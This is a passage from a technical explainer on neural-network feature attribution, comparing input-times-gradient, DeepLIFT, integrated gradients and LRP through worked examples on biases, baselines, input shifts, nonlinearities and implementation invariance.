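DeepLIFT starts from a pre-activation of −1 at the zero baseline. The pre-activation rises by 3 and the output by 2, so the multiplier is 2/3 and the attributions are (4/3, 2/3). For integrated gradients, the ReLU is off for the first third of the path and on for the rest, so the average derivative is also 2/3 and the attributions are the same. Both methods in effect divide the −1 between the two inputs in proportion to their size.

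The identity also gives a formula for the gap between the totals. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both add up to S(x) − S(0). Applying the identity at x and at the zero input, then subtracting, gives

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ − [S(x) − S(0)] = Σⱼ bⱼ × (∂S/∂bⱼ at 0 − ∂S/∂bⱼ at x)

So a bias adds to the gap only if the output's derivative with respect to that bias differs between the baseline and the input. For a bias on the output score, this derivative is 1 everywhere, so the bias adds nothing. The bias in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) also adds nothing at the input (2, 1), because the unit is on at both ends of the path. All three methods give the attributions (2, 1).

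If every ReLU has the same on-off state at the baseline and at the input, the three methods agree whatever the biases are. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set and the derivatives are constant along it. Biases can therefore separate the methods only by allowing some ReLU to switch between the baseline and the input.

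In the threshold unit, a negative bias made the input-times-gradient total too large, but a negative bias can also make it too small. Suppose the three-unit network from the proof, F = ReLU(3h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃), has a bias of −2 on h₂, so that h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). At (3, 1), h₁ and h₂ are both 2, h₃ is 0, and F is 4. The derivatives are still 2 and −4, so input-times-gradient gives (6, −4), which adds up to 2. The bias reaches the output through a weight of −1, so it contributes the missing (−2) × (−1) = 2. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give (7.5, −3.5), which adds up to 4.

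A bias affects input-times-gradient only by changing which ReLUs are on. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that derivatives with respect to the input do not change when a hidden unit's bias changes slightly, or when the output bias changes by any amount. If the bias in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) falls from −1 to −2.9, the output at (2, 1) falls from 2 to 0.1, but input-times-gradient still gives (2, 1). The attributions from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients fall to about (0.067, 0.033).

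Armenta (2026) confirmed the bias identity numerically in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*. The paper arranges a network's attributions in a "knowledge matrix", with a row for each class, a column for each input and a final column for the combined biases. In a ReLU network, the input columns hold the input-times-gradient attributions, and each row sums to its class score. On AlexNet, the identity held to within 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error in double precision.

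Armenta records two sources of error in this check. Dropout, which disables random units during training, has to be off, because otherwise each pass through the network uses different units. With dropout on, the discrepancy on a trained AlexNet reached 0.9 of the largest class score. Single-precision arithmetic also caused errors on ResNet-152, where rows missed their scores by up to 0.295, and double precision reduced the error to about 10⁻¹⁴.

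### How much the biases carry in trained networks

The bias terms can hold much of what a classifier has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A model that used only the bias part of its scores still classified more than 30% of the test images correctly, where guessing would get about 1%. This is possible because each image determines which ReLUs are on, and therefore which biases reach the output and with what weight. The result shows that input-times-gradient can leave out a part of the score that varies with the image, though the accuracy does not directly measure the gap between attribution methods.

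Srinivas and Fleuret also count as biases the constants that normalisation layers add, and found them often much larger than the explicit ones.

A convolutional layer applies its bias at every position in the image, so each layer's bias terms form a picture. To display these terms, Srinivas and Fleuret enlarge each picture to the size of the input and add it to the input-times-gradient map. The resulting map is only approximate and no longer adds up to the score, because it uses absolute values, rescales each layer and leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

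### Whether the credit belongs to the inputs or the biases

FullGrad and DeepLIFT both account for output that input-times-gradient misses, but they can credit it to different things. Srinivas and Fleuret use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a one-input version of the saturated network. At x = 2 the output is 1, but input-times-gradient again gives x no credit. FullGrad credits the full 1 to the outer constant. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, with a zero baseline, credit it to x, because the output was 0 when x was 0. FullGrad describes the linear formula that applies at x = 2, while the other two describe the change in output between x = 0 and x = 2. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to credit the constants because the answer then does not depend on a baseline.

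They also prove that a map with one number per input cannot, in general, have both properties. Within a region where no ReLU switches, a network with d inputs computes a linear formula with d weights and one constant. A list of d numbers that depends only on this formula cannot encode all d + 1 of the formula's parameters, so it cannot always determine the output. A complete method such as integrated gradients avoids this limit by using the network's behaviour outside the region.

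That has a drawback, which Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate with a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and to 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The function is 0 elsewhere, so it has jumps that no ReLU network can reproduce exactly. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The input with the larger attribution changes from x₂ to x₁, although the same formula, 3x₁ + x₂, holds at all three points. They call this counter-intuitive, but it follows from the definition of integrated gradients, because x₂ has the larger effect near the baseline.

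### Moving the zero

Whether a network has biases depends partly on how its users encode the inputs. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has none, and at (2, 1) all three methods give (2, 1). Now add 1 to each input and give the unit a bias of −2 to compensate. The new unit computes the same output from the re-encoded data, but its input is now (3, 2), and the methods no longer agree:

| Unit and input | Baseline | Input-times-gradient | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients |
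|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

In the second row, the pre-activation rises from −2 to 3 and the output from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/5. In the third row, the baseline has moved with the data, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients return to their original answer. Input-times-gradient has no baseline to move, but multiplying the derivative by the distance from (1, 1) instead of by the input would also restore its answer of (2, 1).

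Adding a constant mᵢ to input i and adjusting the biases to compensate leaves the network's predictions and derivatives unchanged, so the input-times-gradient attribution to that input changes by exactly mᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. For example, if a network adjusted in this way receives a temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius, the attribution to temperature changes by 273.15 times the derivative. This happens even in a linear model, where all three methods give the same attribution if the baseline is zero in the chosen unit, but the value they give depends on that unit.

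The three methods therefore agree exactly, even with nonzero biases, if some input x′ brings every pre-activation in the network to zero and all three methods measure from x′. This requires a single shift of the inputs that cancels all the first-layer biases, and later layers without biases. Such a shift usually doesn't exist when the first layer has more units than inputs.

A nonzero baseline can make the methods disagree even in a network without biases. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), input-times-gradient gives (2, −1). With the baseline (0, 1), the pre-activation rises from −1 to 1, the multiplier is ½, and DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give (1, 0). Input-times-gradient still differs when the input is measured from the same baseline, giving (2, 0).

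Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits they use all zeros, because the background pixels are zero. For DNA they also tried shuffling each sequence several times, using each shuffled version as a baseline and averaging the results.

### Experiments that shift the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested how such a shift affects a trained classifier's attributions. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds, with pixels running from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for pixels running from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, but each first-layer bias b became b − w·m, where w holds the unit's weights and m is the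 shift, here −1 for every pixel. The two networks made identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy.

The plain derivatives were also identical, but the input-times-gradient maps differed because the method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. A pixel encoded as 0 therefore gets no attribution. Black is 0 in the first encoding, so this affects the background, whereas white is 0 in the second, so it affects the brightest parts of the digit.

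Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros changed too, because zeros encode a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline in both encodings, the two maps matched.

They then found that shifting every image by a checkerboard pattern made the black baseline fail too. They set every baseline pixel to the lowest value in the data, so the baseline did not contain the checkerboard. The pattern therefore remained in the difference between image and baseline and appeared in the attribution map.

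In a final experiment, they chose the shift to produce a particular map. If g is the derivative for one image x, and s is the map they want, then the shift m = s/g − x makes input-times-gradient equal s, because (x + m) × g = s. They used a drawing of a cat for s and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from input-times-gradient, integrated gradients with either baseline, and LRP.

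Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attributions can mislead if they respond to a change that doesn't affect the predictions. This is a real weakness of input-times-gradient, because what its zero represents depends on how the data are encoded. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the problem is how the baseline is chosen. If the baseline is shifted along with the data, even by the checkerboard or the cat, both methods give the same attributions as before, but the user has to know about the shift. Kindermans and colleagues note that a person would notice a cat on a picture of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in audio or text. They suggest normalising the data before computing attributions, which removes a known shift but does not protect against every transformation.

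### Tanh

A network can have no biases and a zero baseline and still separate the methods, if its nonlinearity bends. For a single unit tanh(x), DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both attribute the whole output to x, since tanh(0) = 0. Input-times-gradient uses the slope at x, which shrinks as tanh levels off:

| x | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, tanh(x) | Derivative at x | Input-times-gradient |
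|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0997 | 0.990 | 0.0990 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 | 0.0009 |

Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line through the origin and the methods almost agree. At x = 2, input-times-gradient gives about a seventh of what the others give. It peaks at about 0.45 near x = 0.77 and then declines, so a larger input gets less credit although it produces a larger output. (In networks with several layers of tanh units, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can also differ from each other.)

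Srinivas and Fleuret extend their identity to such functions by adding a term they call an implicit bias, f(z) − f′(z) × z, which is the height at which the tangent to f at z crosses the vertical axis. At z = 2 it is 0.964 − 0.141 = 0.823 for tanh, and for a ReLU it is always 0. Including every unit's implicit bias among the biases makes the identity exact for any differentiable nonlinearity, which Armenta confirmed on a three-layer sigmoid network.

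Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT on a bias-free tanh network, so it also differs from input-times-gradient there. It uses the factor f(z)/z where input-times-gradient uses the slope of f. Armenta compared the two on a small network with two hidden layers. Over 200 random inputs, path sums computed with f(z)/z differed from the true derivatives by up to 7.8 when the units clipped their pre-activations to the range from −1 to 1, and by up to 7.15 with the shifted unit max(z − 1, 0). With ReLUs and leaky ReLUs, they differed only by rounding errors.

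### Why sigmoid and softplus break epsilon-LRP

The sigmoid equals ½ at zero, and softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU, equals about 0.69. Epsilon-LRP divides these values by z, so without the stabiliser ε its factor f(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. For the sigmoid, Armenta gives values of 5.25 at z = 0.1 and about 500,000 at z = 10⁻⁶, although the sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼. With ε = 0.001 the factor can still reach about 500, so the attributions depend heavily on a setting that was meant to be negligible.

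For σ(x₁ + x₂) at (1, −0.99), the pre-activation is 0.01 and the output is 0.5025. Epsilon-LRP, with ε negligible, gives about 50.25 to x₁ and −49.75 to x₂. These add up to the output, but each is about a hundred times as large. DeepLIFT first subtracts the baseline output of ½, which leaves a change of 0.0025. The multiplier is then ¼, and the attributions are 0.25 and about −0.25.

Ancona and colleagues saw the effect in convolutional networks they trained on MNIST. With sigmoid or softplus units, epsilon-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few pixels and diverged from the other methods. They suspected that the unbounded factor caused this. They also observed that f(z)/z is the average slope of f between 0 and z only if f(0) = 0. Sigmoid and softplus don't meet this condition, so epsilon-LRP loses its connection to gradients in networks that use them.

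The sigmoid's value of ½ at zero acts like a hidden bias. Since σ(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), we can rewrite any sigmoid unit as a tanh unit and move the constant ½ into the biases of the next layer. The rewritten network computes the same function, and DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for both versions, but epsilon-LRP does not. In the example above, epsilon-LRP gives x₁ about 50.25 in the sigmoid version but 0.25 in the tanh version, where the ½ is part of the output bias and the rule no longer divides it by the small pre-activation.

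## How closely DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give identical attributions in a network with one hidden layer followed by a weighted sum, whatever the biases and the baseline. In deeper networks they generally differ, although each method's attributions still add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues call DeepLIFT "most often a good approximation" of integrated gradients, because the two correlated highly on most of the trained networks they tested.

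### One hidden layer

Let hidden unit k have the pre-activation zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ xᵢ + bₖ, and let the score be

S(x) = c + Σₖ vₖ f(zₖ)

Each zₖ is a weighted sum of the inputs. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline to x, zₖ therefore moves at constant speed from its baseline value zₖ⁰ to its final value. Integrated gradients needs the average of f′(zₖ) along that line, and the fundamental theorem of calculus supplies it:

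∫₀¹ f′(zₖ⁰ + α(zₖ − zₖ⁰)) dα = [f(zₖ) − f(zₖ⁰)] / (zₖ − zₖ⁰)

The right-hand side is DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier. Both methods then multiply by the same weights and the same distance from the baseline, so

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Σₖ vₖ wₖᵢ × [f(zₖ) − f(zₖ⁰)] / (zₖ − zₖ⁰)

for both. If zₖ is the same at the baseline and the input, the ratio is 0/0. In that case f′(zₖ) is constant along the line, and DeepLIFT falls back on the same derivative.

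*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* does this calculation for a single unit, and summing the units with weights vₖ extends it to the layer. The nonlinearity can be smooth, like tanh, or piecewise linear, like the ReLU, but it must be continuous. A step function's derivative is zero on both sides of its jump, so integrated gradients would miss a change in output that DeepLIFT's ratio includes.

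For example, take

S = 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

at (2, 2) with a zero baseline. The first pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and the second from −1 to 3, so the multipliers are ½ and ¾. Along the line, the first ReLU is on for the last half and the second for the last three quarters, which gives the same two numbers. Both methods attribute 0.5 to x₁ and −1.5 to x₂, and the sum is the output, −1. Input-times-gradient gives (2, −2).

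### Why a second hidden layer breaks the equality

In a deeper network, each path from an input to the score passes through several nonlinearities. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the pre-activations along one path. Both methods add up the paths and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, but they assign different factors to a path:

- Integrated gradients: product of the weights × average along the line of [f′(z₁) × f′(z₂) × …]
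- DeepLIFT: product of the weights × [average of f′ from z₁⁰ to z₁] × [average of f′ from z₂⁰ to z₂] × …

One reason the two methods disagree is that slopes can vary together along the line. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the slopes are uncorrelated, and the slopes of two ReLUs that switch on at the same point are strongly correlated.

The other source of disagreement is that a pre-activation in the second layer depends on inputs that have already passed through nonlinearities, so it can change at an uneven rate, or even reverse direction, as the input moves steadily along the line. Integrated gradients weights each slope by how much of the line it applies to, while DeepLIFT weights it by how much of the pre-activation's range it covers.

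For a path with two nonlinearities, the two errors add up exactly. If m₂ is DeepLIFT's multiplier at the second nonlinearity, then, leaving out the weights,

integrated gradients' factor − DeepLIFT's factor = covariance of f′(z₁) and f′(z₂) + average of f′(z₁) × (average of f′(z₂) − m₂)

where the covariance and the averages are taken along the line.

A small network shows both errors at once:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂) − 1)

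At (2, 2) the inner ReLUs output 1 and 2, so F = 2. All derivatives are 1, so input-times-gradient gives (2, 2), which adds up to 4.

On the line from zero, the inputs are (2α, 2α). The first inner ReLU and the outer ReLU both switch on at α = ½, and the second inner ReLU is on throughout. Each input's derivative is therefore 1 on the second half of the line, so integrated gradients gives (1, 1).

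DeepLIFT's multipliers at the inner ReLUs are ½ and 1. The outer pre-activation goes from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the outer multiplier is 2/3. The attributions are 2 × ½ × 2/3 = 2/3 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 2/3 = 4/3 for x₂.

| Path from | Integrated gradients' factor | Covariance | Speed term | DeepLIFT's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | 2/3 |

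The outer pre-activation rises from −1 to 0 over the first half of the line. It covers the remaining two thirds of its range, from 0 to 2, over the second half, when the first inner ReLU is on. The outer ReLU's slope therefore averages ½ along the line but 2/3 over the pre-activation's range. Subtracting the covariance and the speed term from the second column gives the last column.

With both biases removed, F becomes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)), and all three methods give (2, 2), as the earlier proof requires.

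The two methods can rank the inputs in opposite orders. At (2, 1.8), where the original network outputs 1.8, integrated gradients attributes about 0.95 to x₁ and 0.85 to x₂, while DeepLIFT attributes about 0.64 to x₁ and 1.16 to x₂.

It would be a mistake to read every such gap as an error on DeepLIFT's part. Consider

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(1 − x₁) − 1)

at (2, 2), where the output is 1. The unit that depends on x₁ switches off at α = ½, just as the outer ReLU switches on. At no point on the line does a small change in x₁ affect the output, so integrated gradients gives (0, 1). DeepLIFT multiplies the separate averages, ½ and 1/3, and gives (1/3, 2/3). Yet setting x₁ to zero removes the whole output, because F(0, 2) = 0. Here DeepLIFT is a poor approximation of integrated gradients and arguably the better description of what x₁ contributes.

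Depth does not always make DeepLIFT and integrated gradients disagree. If the later ReLUs stay on along the whole line, they add neither covariance nor a speed error, which is why the two methods agreed on the earlier three-unit network once it had a bias of −2. They also agree if the output depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum u = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ + b, however many layers follow. Both methods then divide the credit in proportion to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and completeness fixes the total. In tanh(tanh(u)), for example, the covariance and the speed error are both nonzero but cancel.

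### Units that multiply or select

The results so far cover nonlinearities with a single input. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the trouble with products using the function

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

Take the input (3, 2) and a zero baseline. Both factors are 2, so h = 4. The methods give:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary gradient at the product | 4 | 4 | 8 |
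| DeepLIFT, 2016 product rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

The second row follows Ancona and colleagues' version. The product's derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor's final value, 2, and the multipliers at the ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. The attributions are therefore 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. They sum to 8, twice the output, so completeness fails. Ancona and colleagues advise against this version for networks with multiplicative units, such as the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals.

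The first DeepLIFT paper (Shrikumar et al., 2016) already had a rule for products that restores completeness. For a product of a and b, it sets the multiplier of a to b⁰ + ½Δb and that of b to a⁰ + ½Δa, so each multiplier is the average of the other factor's baseline and input values. Both multipliers are 1 here, so the attributions are 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for x₂. These attributions still differ from those of integrated gradients. The two methods would agree if both factors grew at a constant rate along the line from baseline to input, but ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the line. ReLU(x₂) is already large while ReLU(x₁ − 1) grows, so integrated gradients gives x₁ the larger share.

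Max-pooling can break completeness too. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of two values, which move from (0, 1) at the baseline to (3, 2) at the input, so the output rises by 2. Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient, which gives attributions of (3, 0), a total of 3. They state that their version of DeepLIFT is complete in the absence of multiplicative units, but completeness also requires that each pool select the same value at the baseline and at the input, or that the totals match for some other reason. The 2016 rule for max-pooling gives (2, 0), which is complete. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, 0.5), because each value is the larger one for half of the straight path from baseline to input.

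Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper also has a rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. The rule divides the straight line from the baseline to the input wherever a different sum becomes the largest, then weights each sum's coefficients by the length of its segment. This computes integrated gradients exactly for one unit and would give (1.5, 0.5) here.

### Integrated gradients applied layer by layer

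*A General Taylor Framework* states the single-unit equality as a theorem and concludes that DeepLIFT is a "layerwise Integrated Gradients". This is correct if we treat each unit as a separate function of the layer below. For each unit, DeepLIFT in effect draws a straight line from the unit's baseline inputs to its actual inputs and computes integrated gradients along it. It then passes the results down to lower layers using the chain rule for multipliers.

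Integrated gradients changes a network's input along a straight line, but the resulting path of the hidden activations need not be straight. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) prove that a hidden unit's "total conductance", the portion of integrated gradients that flows through it, equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer along the path that the activations actually take.

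In the network with F = 2, the two inner ReLUs start at (0, 0), reach (0, 1) halfway and end at (1, 2). The outer ReLU is on only in the second half, when both activations rise by 1, so integrated gradients gives each a contribution of 1. Along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the outer ReLU would switch on a third of the way through, and the contributions would be 2/3 and 4/3, which are the DeepLIFT attributions. The two methods disagree here only because DeepLIFT replaces the bent path of the activations with a straight line.

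Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, restate the theorem and say explicitly that it applies when the output is one unit and the inputs are the features in the layer below. They expand that output as a Taylor series around the baseline. A term with one variable is attributed to that variable, and a term with several is divided among them in proportion to their exponents. For example, x₁ gets two thirds of a term in x₁²x₂, and x₂ gets one third.

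Their summary table prints this same formula for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which makes the methods look identical. They are not, even without biases and with a zero baseline. Take a network of squaring units,

F = (x₁² + x₂)² = x₁⁴ + 2x₁²x₂ + x₂²

at (1, 1), where F = 4. Integrated gradients divides the mixed term 2 to 1 and gives (7/3, 5/3). The output unit in DeepLIFT receives x₁² as a single quantity. From there the mixed term contains two variables with exponent 1, so DeepLIFT divides it equally and gives (2, 2).

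Deng and colleagues tested their formulas against computed attributions for seven methods. They left out DeepLIFT and the other layer-by-layer methods because the formulas mainly explain rules for a single layer. They still list DeepLIFT among the methods that satisfy all their principles of faithful attribution, but that conclusion also applies to one layer at a time, and extending it to a deep network requires a separate argument.

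### The implementation-invariance objection

DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, which Sundararajan and colleagues call a failure of implementation invariance. They argue that invariance should be required because attribution means dividing credit for an output among the inputs, and that definition does not involve the network's internal arrangement. Training could also produce either of two equivalent sets of weights for reasons unrelated to the task.

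Their counterexample uses

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there both networks output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions are:

| Network | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
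| g | (3, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In f, the inner ReLUs never switch between the baseline and the input, so the outer pre-activation changes linearly along the path and DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients. In g, the bias sits inside the first ReLU. That unit's multiplier is 2/3 and the outer one's is 1, so DeepLIFT attributes 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 to x₁. How well DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients therefore depends on the particular network, and can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

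The objection also applies to networks without biases. A network can compute x₁x₂x₃ as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). At (1, 1, 1), DeepLIFT with the 2016 product rule gives (¼, ¼, ½) for the first order and (½, ¼, ¼) for the second. Integrated gradients gives each input ⅓ either way.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, and they print an inequality between a ratio of differences and a product of two such ratios. As printed, the two sides are equal, because the intermediate difference cancels. The chain rule does hold for finite differences when there is a single intermediate quantity, which is why depth caused no problem when the network depended on one weighted sum. The failure arises when several intermediate quantities change together and DeepLIFT has to divide the credit among them.

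They also list LRP as violating the axiom on this example, but whether it does depends on the version of LRP. If the denominator leaves out the bias, LRP gives the same numbers as DeepLIFT here and also violates the axiom. Epsilon-LRP with the full pre-activation equals input-times-gradient in a ReLU network, so it gives (3, −1) for both f and g.

Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, accept the objection in their 2018 paper. They acknowledge that DeepLIFT uses a network's internal structure and could give "slightly different results" for equivalent networks, but they point to its speed and accuracy. On hidden units of a digit classifier, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule took about 14 seconds, while integrated gradients with ten steps took 564 seconds, though the developers say better batching would make integrated gradients faster.

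To measure accuracy, they reset the 10% of a layer's units that were furthest from their baseline values and compared the change in score with the sum of those units' attributions. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 256 for integrated gradients and 146 for DeepLIFT's default settings, which use RevealCancel in the fully connected layers. The version of DeepLIFT that approximates integrated gradients uses Rescale throughout, and its error was 255, almost the same as that of integrated gradients.

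A stronger defence is that working layer by layer allows uses that a single integral over the whole system does not. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend the Rescale rule to chains of models, including decision trees, which have no useful gradients. A bank can calculate how much an applicant's credit score contributed to its decision and send that amount to the credit company, which divides it among the inputs to its own model. At every stage the attributions add up to the change in the final output, and neither company has to reveal its model.

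The extension also depends on structure in another way. If an intermediate score is the same for the applicant and the baseline, the rule passes nothing back through it, even if the inputs behind it changed and their effects cancelled out. Suppose the first model computes x₁ − x₂ + 1 and the second returns that result unchanged. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the rule gives (0, 0), whereas integrated gradients gives (1, −1). Chen and colleagues concede that their method is not guaranteed to be implementation invariant. They recommend it for debugging and for finding leads worth investigating, and suggest that high-stakes decisions may call for methods with such guarantees or for interpretable models.

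None of these replies removes the objection. They give reasons to accept an attribution that depends on how the network is arranged, which is reasonable when studying only that network. The objection is stronger when comparing two trained models, because their DeepLIFT attributions can differ even if both models compute the same function.

### Small changes in the input

Although Sarpong and Commey cite a nonexistent theorem for it, their claim that the two methods coincide for small input changes is largely right.

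In a ReLU network, a small enough step away from the baseline switches no ReLU, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly. They still agree if a unit's pre-activation is exactly zero at the baseline, because over a short distance that unit behaves like one without a bias.

Suppose the units are smooth, such as tanh, and the input is a small distance t from the baseline. DeepLIFT's multiplier at a unit is then f′(z⁰) + ½f″(z⁰)Δz, plus terms of order t². Integrated gradients averages the product of slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. Over a short line, this product changes at a nearly constant rate, so its average is close to its value at the midpoint. The product of DeepLIFT's multipliers has the same constant terms and terms of order t, so it differs from this average by order t². Both methods then multiply by the change in the input, which is of order t, so their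 attributions differ by order t³. Halving the distance to the baseline therefore makes the gap between the attributions about eight times smaller.

However, both attributions also shrink, so the relative gap may not. For the squaring network at (t, t), the gap is t³/3 for each input. Integrated gradients attributes t⁴ + (4/3)t³ to x₁, and DeepLIFT attributes t⁴ + t³. DeepLIFT's figure is 14% lower at t = 1 and 23% lower at t = 0.1, and the difference approaches 25% as t approaches zero. The relative gap persists because the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero at the baseline, which makes the matching leading terms zero.

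*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a paper on concept-based explanations of vision models, describes DeepLIFT's multipliers as finite-difference approximations of derivatives when the baseline is close to the input. That is accurate, but users rarely choose such a baseline. A black image, for example, is far from a photograph, and many ReLUs may switch on or off between the two.

The gap also does not grow smoothly with distance. In the two-layer example, both methods give (0, 0) for inputs (t, t) up to t = 1. At t = 1.1 the output is 0.2, which integrated gradients splits as (0.1, 0.1) and DeepLIFT as about (0.017, 0.183). This gap is a larger share of the output than the gap at t = 2.

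The limit suggests a way to improve DeepLIFT. The line from baseline to input can be split into short segments, with DeepLIFT applied to each segment using its starting point as the baseline, and the results added up. The summed attributions are complete for any number of segments and approach integrated gradients as the segments shrink. In the two-layer example, two segments are enough to match integrated gradients. The attributions are (0, 0) from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (2, 2). Each segment requires another pass, so DeepLIFT's speed advantage shrinks as segments are added.

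### How large the gap can be

No one appears to have published a bound on the difference between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in a deep network. Ancona and colleagues rely on experiments, and the layer-by-layer theorems do not cover how the differences accumulate.

A crude bound for ReLU networks follows from the path formulas. A ReLU's slope and its Rescale multiplier both lie between 0 and 1, so for each path the two methods' slope factors differ by at most 1. Therefore

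|gap for input i| ≤ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| × Σ over paths |product of the weights|

In the two-layer example, the bound allows a gap of up to 2, and the actual gap is 1/3. For large networks the bound is almost useless. With three hidden layers of 1,000 units, each input has a billion paths to the score, and the bound does not account for any cancellation between them.

The size of the output change cannot provide a much better general guarantee. Take

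F = ReLU(100 ReLU(x₁ − 0.999) + x₂ − 1)

at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, where F = 0.1. Integrated gradients gives about (0.099, 0.001), so x₁ gets 99% of the credit. DeepLIFT gives about (0.009, 0.091), so x₂ gets 91%. Almost all the growth in output happens in the last thousandth of the line, when both ReLUs are on and x₁ acts through a weight of 100. DeepLIFT averages the first ReLU's slope over its whole range, gets 0.001, and loses the fact that the slope is 1 exactly when it matters. Trained networks may seldom contain anything this extreme, but a useful bound would have to rule it out through conditions on the weights or the data.

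The gap is harder to measure in practice because software usually approximates integrated gradients too, by sampling. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes the integral exactly for ReLU networks by finding the points where the line crosses from one linear piece of the network to the next. Between these points, the derivatives are constant. On three classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the usual sampled version with a black baseline had a mean relative error of 25% to 45%. Checking that the attributions add up to the change in output can miss such errors, because too much attribution on one pixel can offset too little on another. A measured difference between DeepLIFT and sampled integrated gradients may therefore come partly from the sampling.

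## Normalisation, attention and gating in current networks

Removing the additive biases makes the three methods agree in a ReLU network with a zero baseline, but not in most networks now in use. Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that many open-weight language models already omit biases from their linear layers. These models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens and give each token a vector, its embedding. They also contain normalisation, softmax attention and smooth or gated activations, none of which is positively homogeneous of degree 1.

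| Component | Degree in its own input |
|---|---|
| Linear layer or convolution without biases | 1 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max-pooling, average pooling | 1 |
| Batch normalisation at inference | 1 if its shift is zero, otherwise none |
| Layer or RMS normalisation, ignoring the stabilising constant | 0 |
| Softmax attention | none |
| Attention without the softmax or biases | 3 |
| GELU and Swish activations | none |
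| ReLU gate times a linear signal | 2 |
| Swish gate times a linear signal | none |
| Skip connection around a branch | 1 if the branch has degree 1, otherwise none |

If a component is homogeneous, its input-times-gradient attributions add up to its degree of homogeneity times its output, by Euler's theorem. They therefore add up to zero for a component of degree 0 and to three times the output for one of degree 3.

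### Batch normalisation

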